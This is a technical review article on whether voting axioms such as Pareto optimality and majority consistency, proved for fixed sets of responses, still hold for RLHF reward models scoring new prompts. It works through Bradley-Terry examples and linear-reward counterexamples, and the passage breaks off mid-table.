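# Do voting axioms proved for a fixed set of responses hold for a reward model on new prompts?

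## Reward models, voting axioms and the difference between their settings

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, meant to measure how good people would find the response. Developers fit reward models to human judgements and then use them to train chatbots and other language models, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People often disagree about which response is better, but a reward model gives each response a single number, so the disagreement has to be resolved one way or another. Elections and committees also have to reach one result from conflicting preferences, and social choice theory is the mathematical study of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century, and credits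 Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black with developing it in the twentieth.

Social choice theorists judge a voting rule by axioms, which are properties that a reasonable rule should have. One very weak axiom is that if everyone prefers A to B, the outcome must rank A above B. In the last few years, researchers have begun to judge reward models by such axioms too. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that this work usually assumes a fixed, finite set of responses to each prompt. But developers use reward models mostly on text outside any such set, and a guarantee proved for the set may not hold there.

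### From comparisons to a reward model

An annotator, a person who labels training data, reads a prompt with two or more responses and marks which response is better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a typical five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one response, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. Developers commonly record only which response won. The winning response may still be incorrect, since the annotator only compares it with the other responses shown.

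The best-known early case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. Pairs of contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. Many comparisons now come from AI models instead of people, though according to Lambert nobody outside the companies knows the proportions for the latest systems.

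Developers build a reward model from an existing language model. The language model represents a prompt-response pair as a long vector of numbers, called an embedding, and a small added layer converts the embedding into the reward. For example, the reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a human-annotated dataset from NVIDIA, take the vector that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct computes at the end of the response and convert it into one score.

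Fitting the model requires an assumption about how rewards relate to choices. The usual one, the Bradley-Terry model, makes the chance that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ on prompt $x$ a logistic function of the difference in rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. That amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, a sum over all recorded comparisons in which $y^+$ is the winner and $y^-$ the loser:

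$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + e^{\,r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+)}\Big).$$

A comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss if the winner's reward is 2 points higher than the loser's, 0.69 if the rewards are equal, and 2.13 if the winner's reward is 2 points lower. When annotators disagree about two responses, reducing the loss from one comparison increases the loss from another. Suppose two of three annotators prefer A to B and no other comparison affects either response's reward. The loss is then lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the gap at which the formula gives A a two-thirds chance of winning. The loss depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change it, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt.

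Once fitted, the reward model can score any text. Ouyang and colleagues took 31,000 prompts without human labels, had the language model write responses to them, scored each response with the reward model, and trained the language model to get higher scores. The annotators had compared none of these responses.

A linear reward is the easiest place to see how a judgement about one pair of texts affects another pair. The embedding $\phi(x,y)$ stays fixed, and training chooses a single parameter vector $\theta$. The reward is the inner product $\langle\theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle$, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose embeddings have just two numbers (real ones have thousands) and training has produced $\theta = (2,1)$. Response A, with embedding $(1,3)$, gets $2\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 3 = 5$. Response B, with embedding $(2,0)$, gets 4, so A ranks first by 1 point.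 Subtracting B's embedding from A's first gives the same margin, because the difference is $(-1,3)$ and its inner product with $\theta$ is $-2+3 = 1$. The difference between the embeddings is called the comparison direction, and it is the only information about the two candidates that a linear reward uses to rank them.

A different prompt has two responses, P at $(3,1)$ and Q at $(4,-2)$, that no annotator has read. Their difference is again $(-1,3)$. Any $\theta$ that ranks A above B therefore ranks P above Q by the same margin, whether or not people who read both would prefer P.

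Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call the linear reward a convenient special case, since developers often train the embedding together with the final layer. Most of the theorems about axioms nonetheless assume a linear reward.

### Voters, candidates and two axioms

In voting theory, a voter is anyone whose preferences go into the result, a candidate is an option that the voters rank, and a profile is all of the voters' rankings or comparisons. A voting rule takes a profile and returns an outcome, such as a winner or a ranking. A reward model returns scores, but sorting the candidates by score gives a ranking.

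Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply this vocabulary to RLHF. The annotators are the voters, the responses (with their prompts) are the candidates, and training is the voting rule. Bradley-Terry training is one of a family of loss-based rules, which pick the reward function that minimises a total penalty for disagreeing with the voters' comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, also allow written principles, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, to be voters. A helpfulness voter ranks the more helpful response first, and a harmlessness voter ranks the more harmless one first.

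Two axioms carry most of the argument in this literature. Take three voters and three responses to one prompt, ranked from best to worst:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, C, B |
| 3 | C, A, B |

*Pareto optimality*, also known as unanimity, requires the outcome to rank one candidate above another if every voter does. All three voters prefer A to B, so A must rank above B. They don't all agree on any other pair, so C can take any position, and three of the six possible rankings satisfy the axiom.

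*Pairwise majority consistency* requires the outcome to be the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists. In the example, A beats B by three votes to none, A beats C by two to one, and C beats B by two to one. The ranking A, C, B agrees with all three results, so the axiom requires it. For linear rewards, Ge and colleagues apply the axiom only when some parameter vector can produce the majority ranking.

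Sometimes no majority ranking exists. If three voters rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, and pairwise majority consistency requires nothing in this case. Dong and colleagues use such a cycle to show that no assignment of rewards can fit all three comparisons. To fit a two-thirds majority, the winner's reward must exceed the loser's by $\log 2$, so the three gaps would have to add up to $3\log 2$, about 2.08. But the gaps are $r(A)-r(B)$, $r(B)-r(C)$ and $r(C)-r(A)$, which always add up to zero.

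Every standard voting method satisfies Pareto optimality in the classical setting, but only some satisfy pairwise majority consistency. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) had already found, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, that models of the Bradley-Terry kind do not always follow the majority. A failure of Pareto optimality is more alarming, because it means overriding unanimous agreement, the strongest evidence of consensus that voters can supply. Such agreement is rare with many annotators, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the axiom more realistic for principles than for people, because there are few principles and they can easily all favor the same response. For example, a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another should not get the higher reward.

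### Where the settings part

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, set the two problems side by side. Their comparison comes to this:

| | Social choice | Fitting a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list | A structured but infinite space (all prompts and completions), from which annotators see samples |
| Inputs | A fixed set of voters, often with a full ranking from each | Comparisons of some options by some annotators, who may not represent the population |
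| Goal | One winner, or the top few | A score for any option, including one that nobody has seen |
| Evaluation | Axioms, or distortion (the welfare lost in the worst case by the rule's choice) | Accuracy of the reward model, or usefulness of the language model trained on it, over all possible prompts and completions |

The third row shows the largest difference. A reward model must score responses that no annotator has compared, as if the officials who had counted the ballots for five candidates also had to grade a sixth who entered after the polls closed. Dai and Fleisig therefore define a candidate as a prompt-response pair, rather than a response to one given prompt, because the aim is a single function that can score every such pair. A complete ranking of these pairs includes comparisons between answers to different prompts. Annotators do not make such comparisons, and Dai and Fleisig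 have to assume that they are meaningful.

Dai and Fleisig divide a reward model's work into aggregation, which determines the collective preference when annotators disagree about the same outputs, and generalisation, which extends a set of preferences to new outputs. They wrote in 2024 that RLHF research had dealt almost exclusively with generalisation, which is reasonable only if annotators do not disagree in ways that matter. Classical social choice does not address generalisation, because every relevant candidate is already on the ballot. An axiom for reward models should therefore apply to scores and distinguish relations among all options and voters from relations among those seen in training. Dai and Fleisig restate several axioms to meet these requirements.

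Halpern and colleagues further divide generalisation into three kinds: from the responses annotators evaluated to unseen responses, from a curated set of prompts to unseen prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population.

New responses appear even for old prompts. Annotators see only a few of the possible answers, and training then changes the kind of answers the language model writes. Lambert reports that developers try to collect comparisons of text from the current family of models because writing style differs between models.

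How well a reward model does on new prompts depends a good deal on how far they are from the prompts it was trained on. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) separates two tests that are easy to confuse. Held-out prompts from the training source show whether a reward model has learned that source's preferences, while prompts from another source, with its own response style and annotation protocol, show whether what the model learned is still useful there. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, add that the coverage of fixed, pre-labelled test sets is too limited to settle the second question.

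Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the choices of new people. They split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models were 72.4% accurate on the labellers they had learned from and 69.6% accurate on the left-out group. The drop is small, but all the groups came from one pool of screened contractors, so this is weak evidence about the public. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a harder test. Zhou and Li wrote four stylistically different responses to each prompt, then adapted the prompt so that exactly one response suited the user it described. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response 49.27% of the time. Because the user's preference is part of the prompt, this tests how the models handle new prompts as much as new people.

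These are all average accuracies, and a high average does not show that a reward model satisfies an axiom. A reward model might rank 95% of new pairs as most people would and still violate Pareto optimality by reversing one pair on which everyone agrees.

What the axiom forbids depends on the set over which it ranges. Let $C$ be the finite set of candidates in the data and $V$ the set of voters. Pareto optimality on $C$ is the condition

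$$\text{for all } a, b \in C:\quad \text{if } a \succ_i b \text{ for every } i \in V, \text{ then } r(a) > r(b).$$

In deployment, a language model writes responses $y$ and $y'$ to a new prompt $x$, and the reward model scores $(x,y)$ and $(x,y')$. These candidates almost never belong to $C$, so the condition does not cover them. Extending it to them requires assuming that the voters have preferences about texts they were never shown. The linear model makes this assumption by giving each voter their own parameter vector.

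Sparse data can also make the condition vacuous inside $C$. The basic definition in Hollender and Kraiczy protects a comparison only if it appears in every voter's observed list. If only one of many annotators labels each pair, no comparison meets this requirement, so any reward function satisfies the definition. They argue that guarantees should extend to unseen comparisons, because reward models evaluate responses beyond their training data.

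Adding a response can remove the constraints that pairwise majority consistency places on the existing ones. Suppose the three-voter table gains a response D, which the first voter ranks at the top, the second just below C, and the third between C and A. Now A beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by two to one. The majorities no longer form a ranking, so the axiom, which had completely fixed the order of A, B and C, no longer constrains it. Pareto optimality still requires A above B, whatever other responses are added.

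Suppose a rule satisfies an axiom for every pair in $C$. Under what assumptions about the voters, the reward function and the data does the learned reward also satisfy the axiom for pairs outside $C$ that come up in deployment?

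## What an axiom proved for one prompt guarantees

An axiom is simplest to study on a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, each with its own reward. Training can then change one response's reward without changing any other's. With these free scores, Bradley-Terry training ranks the responses exactly as the Borda count, a voting rule, would.

### Bradley-Terry training as a Borda count

The Borda score of a response is the chance that a randomly drawn voter prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. Let $P_x(y \succ z)$ be the share of the population that prefers $y$ to $z$ on prompt $x$, and let $D_x$ be the distribution that supplies the rivals, such as a language model's answers to $x$. Then

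$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_x}\big[P_x(y \succ z)\big].$$

Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for a learner that is given $P_x$ for every pair on the list and can set each response's score freely. If a finite reward function $r^*$ minimises the average Bradley-Terry loss over pairs drawn from $D_x$, then $r^*(y) > r^*(y')$ exactly when $\text{Borda}(y) > \text{Borda}(y')$.

The proof starts from the fact that at a minimum, a tiny change to any one reward cannot reduce the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to $r(y)$ must therefore be zero, and free scores give one such equation for each response:

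$$D_x(y)\sum_{z} D_x(z)\,\big(q_{yz} - P_x(y \succ z)\big) = 0.$$

The sum runs over the responses on the list. The first term in the brackets, $q_{yz} = \sigma(r^*(y) - r^*(z))$, is the win rate that the fitted model predicts for $y$ against $z$, and the second is the true win rate. Since $D_x(y)$ is positive for every response on the list, it drops out, which leaves

$$\sum_{z} D_x(z)\,q_{yz} = \text{Borda}(y).$$

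The fitted model therefore gets each response's average win rate right, even if it gets individual match-ups wrong. Each response's Borda score equals $f$ applied to its reward, where $f(t) = \sum_z D_x(z)\,\sigma(t - r^*(z))$. Since $f$ is strictly increasing, sorting by reward gives the same order as sorting by Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the middle identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) restated the theorem for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

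Suppose three annotators rank three responses a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Response a wins 60% of the time against each of the others, so its Borda score is 0.6. Response b wins 40% of the time against a and always against c, so its score is the average, 0.7. Response c wins 40% of the time against a and never against b, so its score is 0.2. Training therefore ranks b first, although a majority prefers a to each of the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same five-voter profile with colours as candidates, and calls the result counterintuitive.

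Solving the equations gives rewards of about 1.24 for a, 1.55 for b and 0 for c (only the differences matter). The predictions that follow from them show where the fit goes wrong:

| Comparison | Share of annotators who agree | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| a over c | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| b over c | 1.00 | 0.82 |

All three predictions are off by about 0.18, but each response's average is correct because the errors cancel. For example, the model underrates a against b and overrates it against c.

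The majority ranking here is a, b, c, so the output b, a, c violates pairwise majority consistency. It keeps the unanimous preference for b over c, as any output with free scores must. If every voter prefers $y$ to $y'$, then any voter who prefers $y'$ to a third response also prefers $y$ to it. So $y$ does at least as well as $y'$ against every other response and wins their direct comparison, which gives it a higher Borda score. Pareto optimality therefore holds for every pair on the list.

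### What the theorem assumes

| Assumption | What the proof needs it for | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Free scores | A separate equation for each response | One function with shared parameters scores all responses |
| Known preferences on every pair | Computing a response's average win rate | Annotators compare only some of the pairs |
| A fixed distribution of rivals | Defining the Borda score | The language model that writes the responses changes over time |
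| A finite minimum | Setting the derivative to zero | Some datasets have no finite minimum |

The Borda winner can depend on how often each response is drawn for comparison. If we count a response drawn against itself as a tie, b beats a in the example only when c makes up more than a fifth of the responses drawn. Below a fifth, a wins, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. Adding near-duplicates of c can also change the winner, because each copy adds to c's share. Everyone prefers b to c, so a language model trained on these rewards will tend to write c less often. The Borda winner among its new responses may then be a, while the reward model still ranks b first.

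The loss has no minimum at finite rewards when some response never loses, because it keeps falling as that response's reward grows. This happens whenever all annotators agree on the best response, a case the theorem should cover if it is to protect unanimous preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on the squares of the rewards. The penalised loss always has exactly one minimum, and the rewards at that minimum still follow the Borda order. They also note that they minimise over all possible functions for the sake of the theory, although in practice the reward might come from a neural network.

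Free scores are the assumption that matters most for new text. A function with free scores is just a table, with one row each for a, b and c in the example. If the language model writes a fourth response, d, the table has no entry for it. The training loss does not contain $r(d)$, so rewards of 100 and −100 for d fit the data equally well. The penalty on squared rewards would set $r(d)$ to zero, the average of the other three rewards. That puts d below a and above c, even if all five annotators would have ranked it first. The problem is worse for a new prompt, because none of its responses has an entry.

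To score d sensibly, a reward model has to tie d's reward to the rewards of responses people have compared. The rewards then can't vary independently, so the proof above no longer applies. Ge and colleagues note that no linear rule can implement the Borda count in general, and call the count "arguably impractical for RLHF".

### Two results for recorded comparisons

The Borda theorem assumes the population's preferences are known. Two other papers start from the comparisons in a dataset, but both still assume a finite list of candidates whose scores can be set independently.

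Noothigattu and colleagues study a broad class of models, including Bradley-Terry, in which each candidate has its own utility and each pair can be compared any number of times. Their definition of Pareto optimality applies only if a wins most of its comparisons with b and also has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other candidate. The fitted utility of a must then be at least as high as b's. They reject the more obvious definition, which would forbid ranking b above a if a has won every recorded comparison between them. If a beat b 100 times, b beat c once and c beat a once, that definition would force all three utilities to be equal, though the data plainly favour a over b.

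Maximum likelihood satisfies this condition. If the fit ranked b above a, swapping their utilities would make the data more probable, so the fit would not have maximized the likelihood. The swap is possible only because each response's utility can be set independently. When two responses share parameters with hundreds of others, it may be impossible to swap their rewards without changing the rewards of the others.

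Noothigattu and colleagues also prove monotonicity, meaning that adding a comparison in which a beats b never lowers a's utility relative to any other candidate and never raises b's. Bradley-Terry does not satisfy pairwise majority consistency, however. In their counterexample, a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. Bradley-Terry gives utilities of 0 to a, 0.316 to b and −1.256 to c, so b comes first even though the majority prefers a to b. When they sampled three-candidate datasets uniformly from those with a consistent majority ranking, Bradley-Terry failed to return that ranking in 16.6% of cases. Failures are therefore not isolated oddities, but this rate is little guide to how often they occur in practice, because real preferences are not uniform samples. Ge and colleagues object that these results depend heavily on some pairs having more comparisons than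 others. For free scores, the axiom fails even without that imbalance, since the five annotators above compare every pair equally often and the majority ranking still loses.

Even when two datasets cover the same candidates, merging them can reverse a ranking they agree on. Suppose that in each dataset a beats c by 6 to 4. In the first, c also beats b by 100 to 1, and in the second, b beats a by 100 to 1. A model fitted to either dataset alone ranks a above c, but a model fitted to both ranks c first and a last, because the two lopsided results outweigh the 12 to 8 majority for a over c. Noothigattu and colleagues find this behaviour perfectly sensible and do not regard following the majority as universally desirable.

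Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) give a more favourable result in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They assume that exactly one person labels each pair of responses, since a second label per pair would double the cost. Under this assumption, Bradley-Terry training satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, which requires a response that beats every other by majority to rank first. With one label per pair, every recorded win rate is 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score is the number of responses it beat. If the labels form a ranking of $n$ responses, the top one has $n-1$ wins, the next $n-2$, and so on down to zero, so sorting by wins recovers the ranking.

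Their proof sets the derivative of the loss to zero, which requires a finite minimum. No such minimum exists here, because the top response in a ranking never loses a comparison. The penalty that Siththaranjan and colleagues add fixes the proof.

The more serious limitation is that when each pair has one label, the "majority" is just the opinion of whoever labelled that pair. If we independently draw one of the five annotators to label each pair, the labels reproduce the population's majority ranking a, b, c only 36% of the time. They form another ranking 40% of the time and a Condorcet cycle the remaining 24%. The cycle gives all three responses the same reward, so b ties with c although everyone prefers b. Xiao and colleagues use a cycle of this kind to show that Pareto optimality fails under their assumption. Their theorem guarantees agreement with the recorded labels, which can differ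 considerably from the population's views.

Xiao and colleagues also consider pairs that have several labels each. If developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, training follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat by majority. When every voter ranks all the responses, this rule satisfies Pareto optimality and both majority axioms. For the five annotators, a beats two rivals, b beats one and c beats none, so the resulting ranking is a, b, c. The guarantee again depends on the model being able to score each response independently. Ge and colleagues show that a linear reward trained on majority labels can violate Pareto optimality.

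### How much this says about deployed models

Xiao and colleagues offer their theorem to explain why RLHF works so well in practice. The theorem can explain at most part of that success, because it defines no reward for responses to prompts outside the data, and people judge a deployed model by those responses.

Dong and colleagues raise a further objection, which applies even to responses in the data. A reward model computes a response's reward from its embedding alone, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same reward. In their example, three responses have the binary features (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and two-thirds of people prefer the third response to the first. An embedding that keeps only the first feature is the same for both of these responses, so any reward model built on it predicts an even split between them, however much data it is trained on.

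The reward model is also only an intermediate step. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model with good aggregation properties may still produce a language model without them. RLHF usually penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the starting probability of each response by $\exp(\beta\, r(y))$, where $\beta$ is larger if the penalty is weaker. The rewards of b and a in the example differ by 0.31, so training raises the odds of b relative to a by a factor of about 1.4 at $\beta = 1$ and about 21 at $\beta = 10$. If the language model was originally 100 times as likely to write a, it still writes a more often in both cases. The Borda order determines which responses get the largest multipliers, but which response is most common also depends heavily on the starting model.

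Defenders of the per-prompt analysis reply that it was never meant to predict all of this. Halpern and colleagues deliberately remove sparse data and shared parameters to isolate the aggregation step, which Dai and Fleisig had found neglected in RLHF research. This rules out other explanations. In the five-annotator example, b beats a even with unlimited data and complete freedom to fit it, so neither more annotation nor a larger model would change the result. The loss causes the result, and changing the loss, for example by training on majority labels, does change the result.

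Siththaranjan and colleagues apply such a diagnosis to a hypothetical chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which support low-income students. Users' income is not an input to the reward model, so the model averages the preferences of richer and poorer users. Training on everyone's comparisons therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which helps the majority slightly but seriously harms students who need the money.

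Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the idea on real data. Some annotators had compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the reward model's training data did not record which standard applied to which comparison. They trained a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number, and it detected the conflict between the two standards. Penalising responses with uncertain scores then made the model much less likely to prefer jailbroken responses, in which a chatbot has been tricked into complying with a harmful request. This improvement in a neural network is good evidence that the diagnosis, which came from an analysis based on free scores, is useful outside that idealised setting.

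It is less clear whether the Borda outcome needs fixing. In the example, two of the five annotators rank a last and none ranks b last, so b is a reasonable compromise. People usually complain that such compromises are bland. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the loss itself, and not only deliberate safety training, can make a chatbot feel like "the safe average".

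A guarantee on a fixed list is enough for some applications, but language models have no such list. For example, Noothigattu and colleagues describe a study in which people compared profiles of kidney patients, and a Bradley-Terry model turned their answers into a ranking of the profiles for use in allocating donated kidneys. If every future patient matches a profile on the list, an axiom that holds for the list also holds in use.

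### Why violations carry further than successes

A whole-function axiom covers every pair of candidates, including pairs absent from the data, so one violated pair is enough to refute it.

A reward function that respects every unanimous preference within a finite set of candidates may still violate one outside it. Let $r$ be such a function for a finite set $C$, and take two candidates outside $C$, d and e, such that every voter prefers d to e. Some other function $r'$ has the same values as $r$ on $C$ but gives e a higher reward than d. No test confined to $C$ can distinguish the two functions, and enlarging $C$ leaves the same problem for pairs outside the larger set. Ruling out $r'$ requires assumptions about which functions training can produce, such as linearity in a known embedding, and about how voters' preferences extend to new text.

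Counterexamples are also limited in what they show. If a reward model violates an axiom on one pair of responses, this shows only that this particular model fails the axiom. A counterexample to a training method shows that the method fails the axiom on at least one dataset, but it may satisfy the axiom on others.

A failure with free scores also does not show that a parametric model fails on the same data. Suppose the embedding of each response is a single number: 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c. A linear reward multiplies these numbers by one parameter $\theta$, so apart from a three-way tie it can produce only two rankings: a, b, c if $\theta$ is positive and c, b, a if it is negative. The loss for the five annotators is lowest at $\theta \approx 0.58$, which gives rewards of about 1.15, 0.58 and 0. The resulting ranking a, b, c is the majority ranking and satisfies both axioms on data where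 free scores violated one of them. The restriction helped because the linear reward cannot produce the Borda ranking b, a, c.

This embedding was a lucky one. It also cannot represent the two annotators who rank b, c, a, whereas Ge and colleagues assume that some parameter vector fits each voter. Instead of relying on luck, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) builds the axioms into the fitting procedure with linear programs, which search for parameters that meet a list of linear constraints. Every solution of its first program satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency on the given candidates, and every solution of its second satisfies Condorcet consistency as well. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training has no such constraints, and with some other embeddings of a, b and c it can reverse even the unanimous preference for b over c.

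## How a shared function can reverse a preference everyone holds

When each response's score can be set independently, Bradley-Terry training keeps every unanimous preference among the responses on its list. Ge and colleagues proved that this guarantee fails when one parameter vector produces all the rewards. The failure can affect a pair in the training data, even if every voter has supplied a full ranking and training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy explain the cause with a one-voter example.

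### One voter and a parameter vector of limited length

Suppose the voter's parameter vector is $(0.5, 1)$ and the three candidates have embeddings $A = (1,0)$, $B = (0,0)$ and $C = (-0.1, 0.1)$. Hollender and Kraiczy allow any voter $(\varepsilon, 1)$ with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, and a third candidate $(-\delta, \delta)$ with any $\delta$ much smaller than $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. The voter's rewards are 0.5 for A, 0.05 for C and 0 for B, so the voter ranks them A, C, B. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on all three comparisons, using only parameter vectors of length 1.

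The minimum is at $\theta \approx (0.998, 0.055)$. This vector gives A a reward of 1.00, B a reward of 0 and C a reward of −0.09, so C now ranks below B. The only voter prefers C to B, so the result violates Pareto optimality. The voter's own vector, shortened to length 1, would have ranked everything correctly, but its loss is higher:

| Comparison | Comparison direction | Length | Loss at the voter's own vector | Loss at the minimum |
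|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.494 | 0.314 |
| A over C | (1.1, −0.1) | 1.10 | 0.512 | 0.289 |
| C over B | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.671 | 0.741 |
| Total | | | 1.677 | 1.344 |

B and C have nearly the same embedding, so no vector of length 1 can separate their rewards by more than 0.14. Getting this comparison completely right instead of completely wrong therefore lowers the loss by only 0.14, while the same change for A and B lowers it by 1. The total loss is lowest when the vector fits the two comparisons between more distant embeddings, which leaves a small loss on B and C.

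Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limit on the vector's length as a finite "budget". Comparisons have more influence over how training uses this budget if their difference vectors are long or point in common directions. The reversal disappears when the limit is high enough, which in this example means above about 4.3, because the two comparisons with long difference vectors then have margins of about 3 and little loss left to remove.

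### The same effect across two prompts

The three candidates above could all be responses to one prompt. The following variant, which adapts the example and does not appear in Hollender and Kraiczy's paper, divides the comparisons between two prompts. Each prompt has two responses. The embeddings of the better and worse response differ by $(1, 0)$ on prompt 1 and by $(-0.1, 0.1)$ on prompt 2. Every voter has the parameter vector $(0.5, 1)$, so they all agree on both prompts. Training minimises the summed loss

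$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \log\big(1 + e^{-\theta_1}\big) + \log\big(1 + e^{-0.1(\theta_2 - \theta_1)}\big)$$

over vectors of length 1. Here are four of them:

| Parameter vector | Margin on prompt 1 | Margin on prompt 2 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.447, 0.894), the voters' own direction | 0.45 | 0.04 | 1.17 |
| (0.707, 0.707) | 0.71 | 0 | 1.09 |
| (0.974, 0.227), the minimum | 0.97 | −0.07 | 1.05 |
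| (1, 0) | 1.00 | −0.10 | 1.06 |

At the minimum of the training loss, the response to prompt 2 that everyone considers worse gets the higher reward. Training on prompt 1 alone would have given $(1, 0)$, and training on prompt 2 alone would have given $(-0.707, 0.707)$. Each ranks the responses to its own prompt correctly, so analyzing the prompts separately would find no violation. The voters' own direction ranks the responses to both prompts correctly, so the two prompts do not conflict.

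The outcome depends on the mix of data, even when the voters' preferences stay the same. The model ranks prompt 2's responses correctly if the training set contains four copies of that comparison, or if the comparison's difference vector is four times as long. If ten prompts supply the direction $(1,0)$, 34 copies of prompt 2's comparison are necessary.

Halpern and colleagues describe the general mechanism. For each comparison, the training objective improves when the preferred response scores higher, and it improves further as the margin grows. Because the prompts share parameters, widening the margin on prompt 1 can change the order of the responses on prompt 2.

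### Disagreement as a limit on the parameters

If the parameter vector can have any length, the one-voter example no longer produces a reversal. Multiplying the voter's vector by a large enough number increases all three margins and brings the loss as close to zero as desired, with every comparison in the right order. Reversals could therefore come from an artificial limit on the vector's length.

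However, Hollender and Kraiczy point out that disagreement among voters creates a similar constraint even when no one imposes one. If two voters prefer A to B and a third prefers B to A, the average loss on the pair is 0.69 at a margin of 0, falls to 0.64 at a margin of $\log 2$ and rises to 1.67 at a margin of 5. Very large margins increase the loss because one voter always disagrees with them. When the disputed comparison directions span the embedding space, this limits the parameter vector in every direction. The vector that best fits the disputed comparisons then also determines how an undisputed pair is ranked.

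Ge and colleagues had already used disagreement in this way to prove their main negative result. That result, their Theorem 3.1, concerns loss-based rules that pick a linear reward. If $\ell(\text{loser's reward} - \text{winner's reward})$ is the penalty for one voter's comparison, such a rule violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency on some dataset under two conditions:

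- $\ell$ takes some value lower than $\ell(0)$;
- $\ell$ is either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex.

The Bradley-Terry loss, the exponential loss and the hinge loss (which is zero once the margin is large enough) all meet both conditions. The first condition excludes losses for which the zero vector is optimal, because that vector gives all the candidates the same score.

The proof starts with three candidates in the plane, $a = (2,1)$, $b = (1,1)$ and $c = (0,0)$. A majority of the voters ranks them $a, b, c$ and the rest rank them in reverse. Each candidate then gets a close copy:

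$$a' = a + (-\varepsilon, 0), \qquad b' = b + (-\varepsilon, 0), \qquad c' = c + (-\varepsilon, \delta\varepsilon).$$

The majority ranks the six candidates $a, a', b, b', c', c$, and the minority ranks them $c', c, b', b, a', a$. Both groups prefer $c'$ to $c$, but they disagree about every other pair.

The argument then has three steps:

1. With only the three original candidates, the best parameter vector has a positive first entry. For the Bradley-Terry loss with a two-thirds majority it is about $(0.47, 0)$.
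2. If $\varepsilon = 0$, each copy sits exactly on its original. The six-candidate loss is then four times the three-candidate loss plus a constant, so the same vectors minimise it.
3. The minimisers move only slightly when $\varepsilon$ becomes slightly positive. The first entry is therefore still positive, and moving from $c$ to $c'$, which is mostly a move to the left, still lowers the reward.

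The agreed comparison cannot prevent this because it is so short. Its effect on the best vector shrinks to nothing as $\varepsilon$ does.

The published proof wrongly gives $(1,1)$ as a parameter vector that produces the majority's ranking. This vector gives $c'$ a reward of $-(1-\delta)\varepsilon$, which is below $c$'s reward of zero. The error matters because, in this model, some parameter vector must produce each voter's ranking. A vector such as $(\delta/2, 1)$ does produce the majority's ranking, so the theorem stands. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* also notes the incorrect vector and that a correction restores the result.

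The reversal does not require a tiny $\varepsilon$. Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, with two voters in the majority and one in the minority. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over all parameter vectors, with no limit on their length, gives $\theta \approx (0.42, 0.09)$:

| Candidate | Embedding | Majority voters' reward, from (0.25, 1) | Minority voter's reward, from (−1, 0) | Fitted reward |
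|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (2, 1) | 1.500 | −2.0 | 0.93 |
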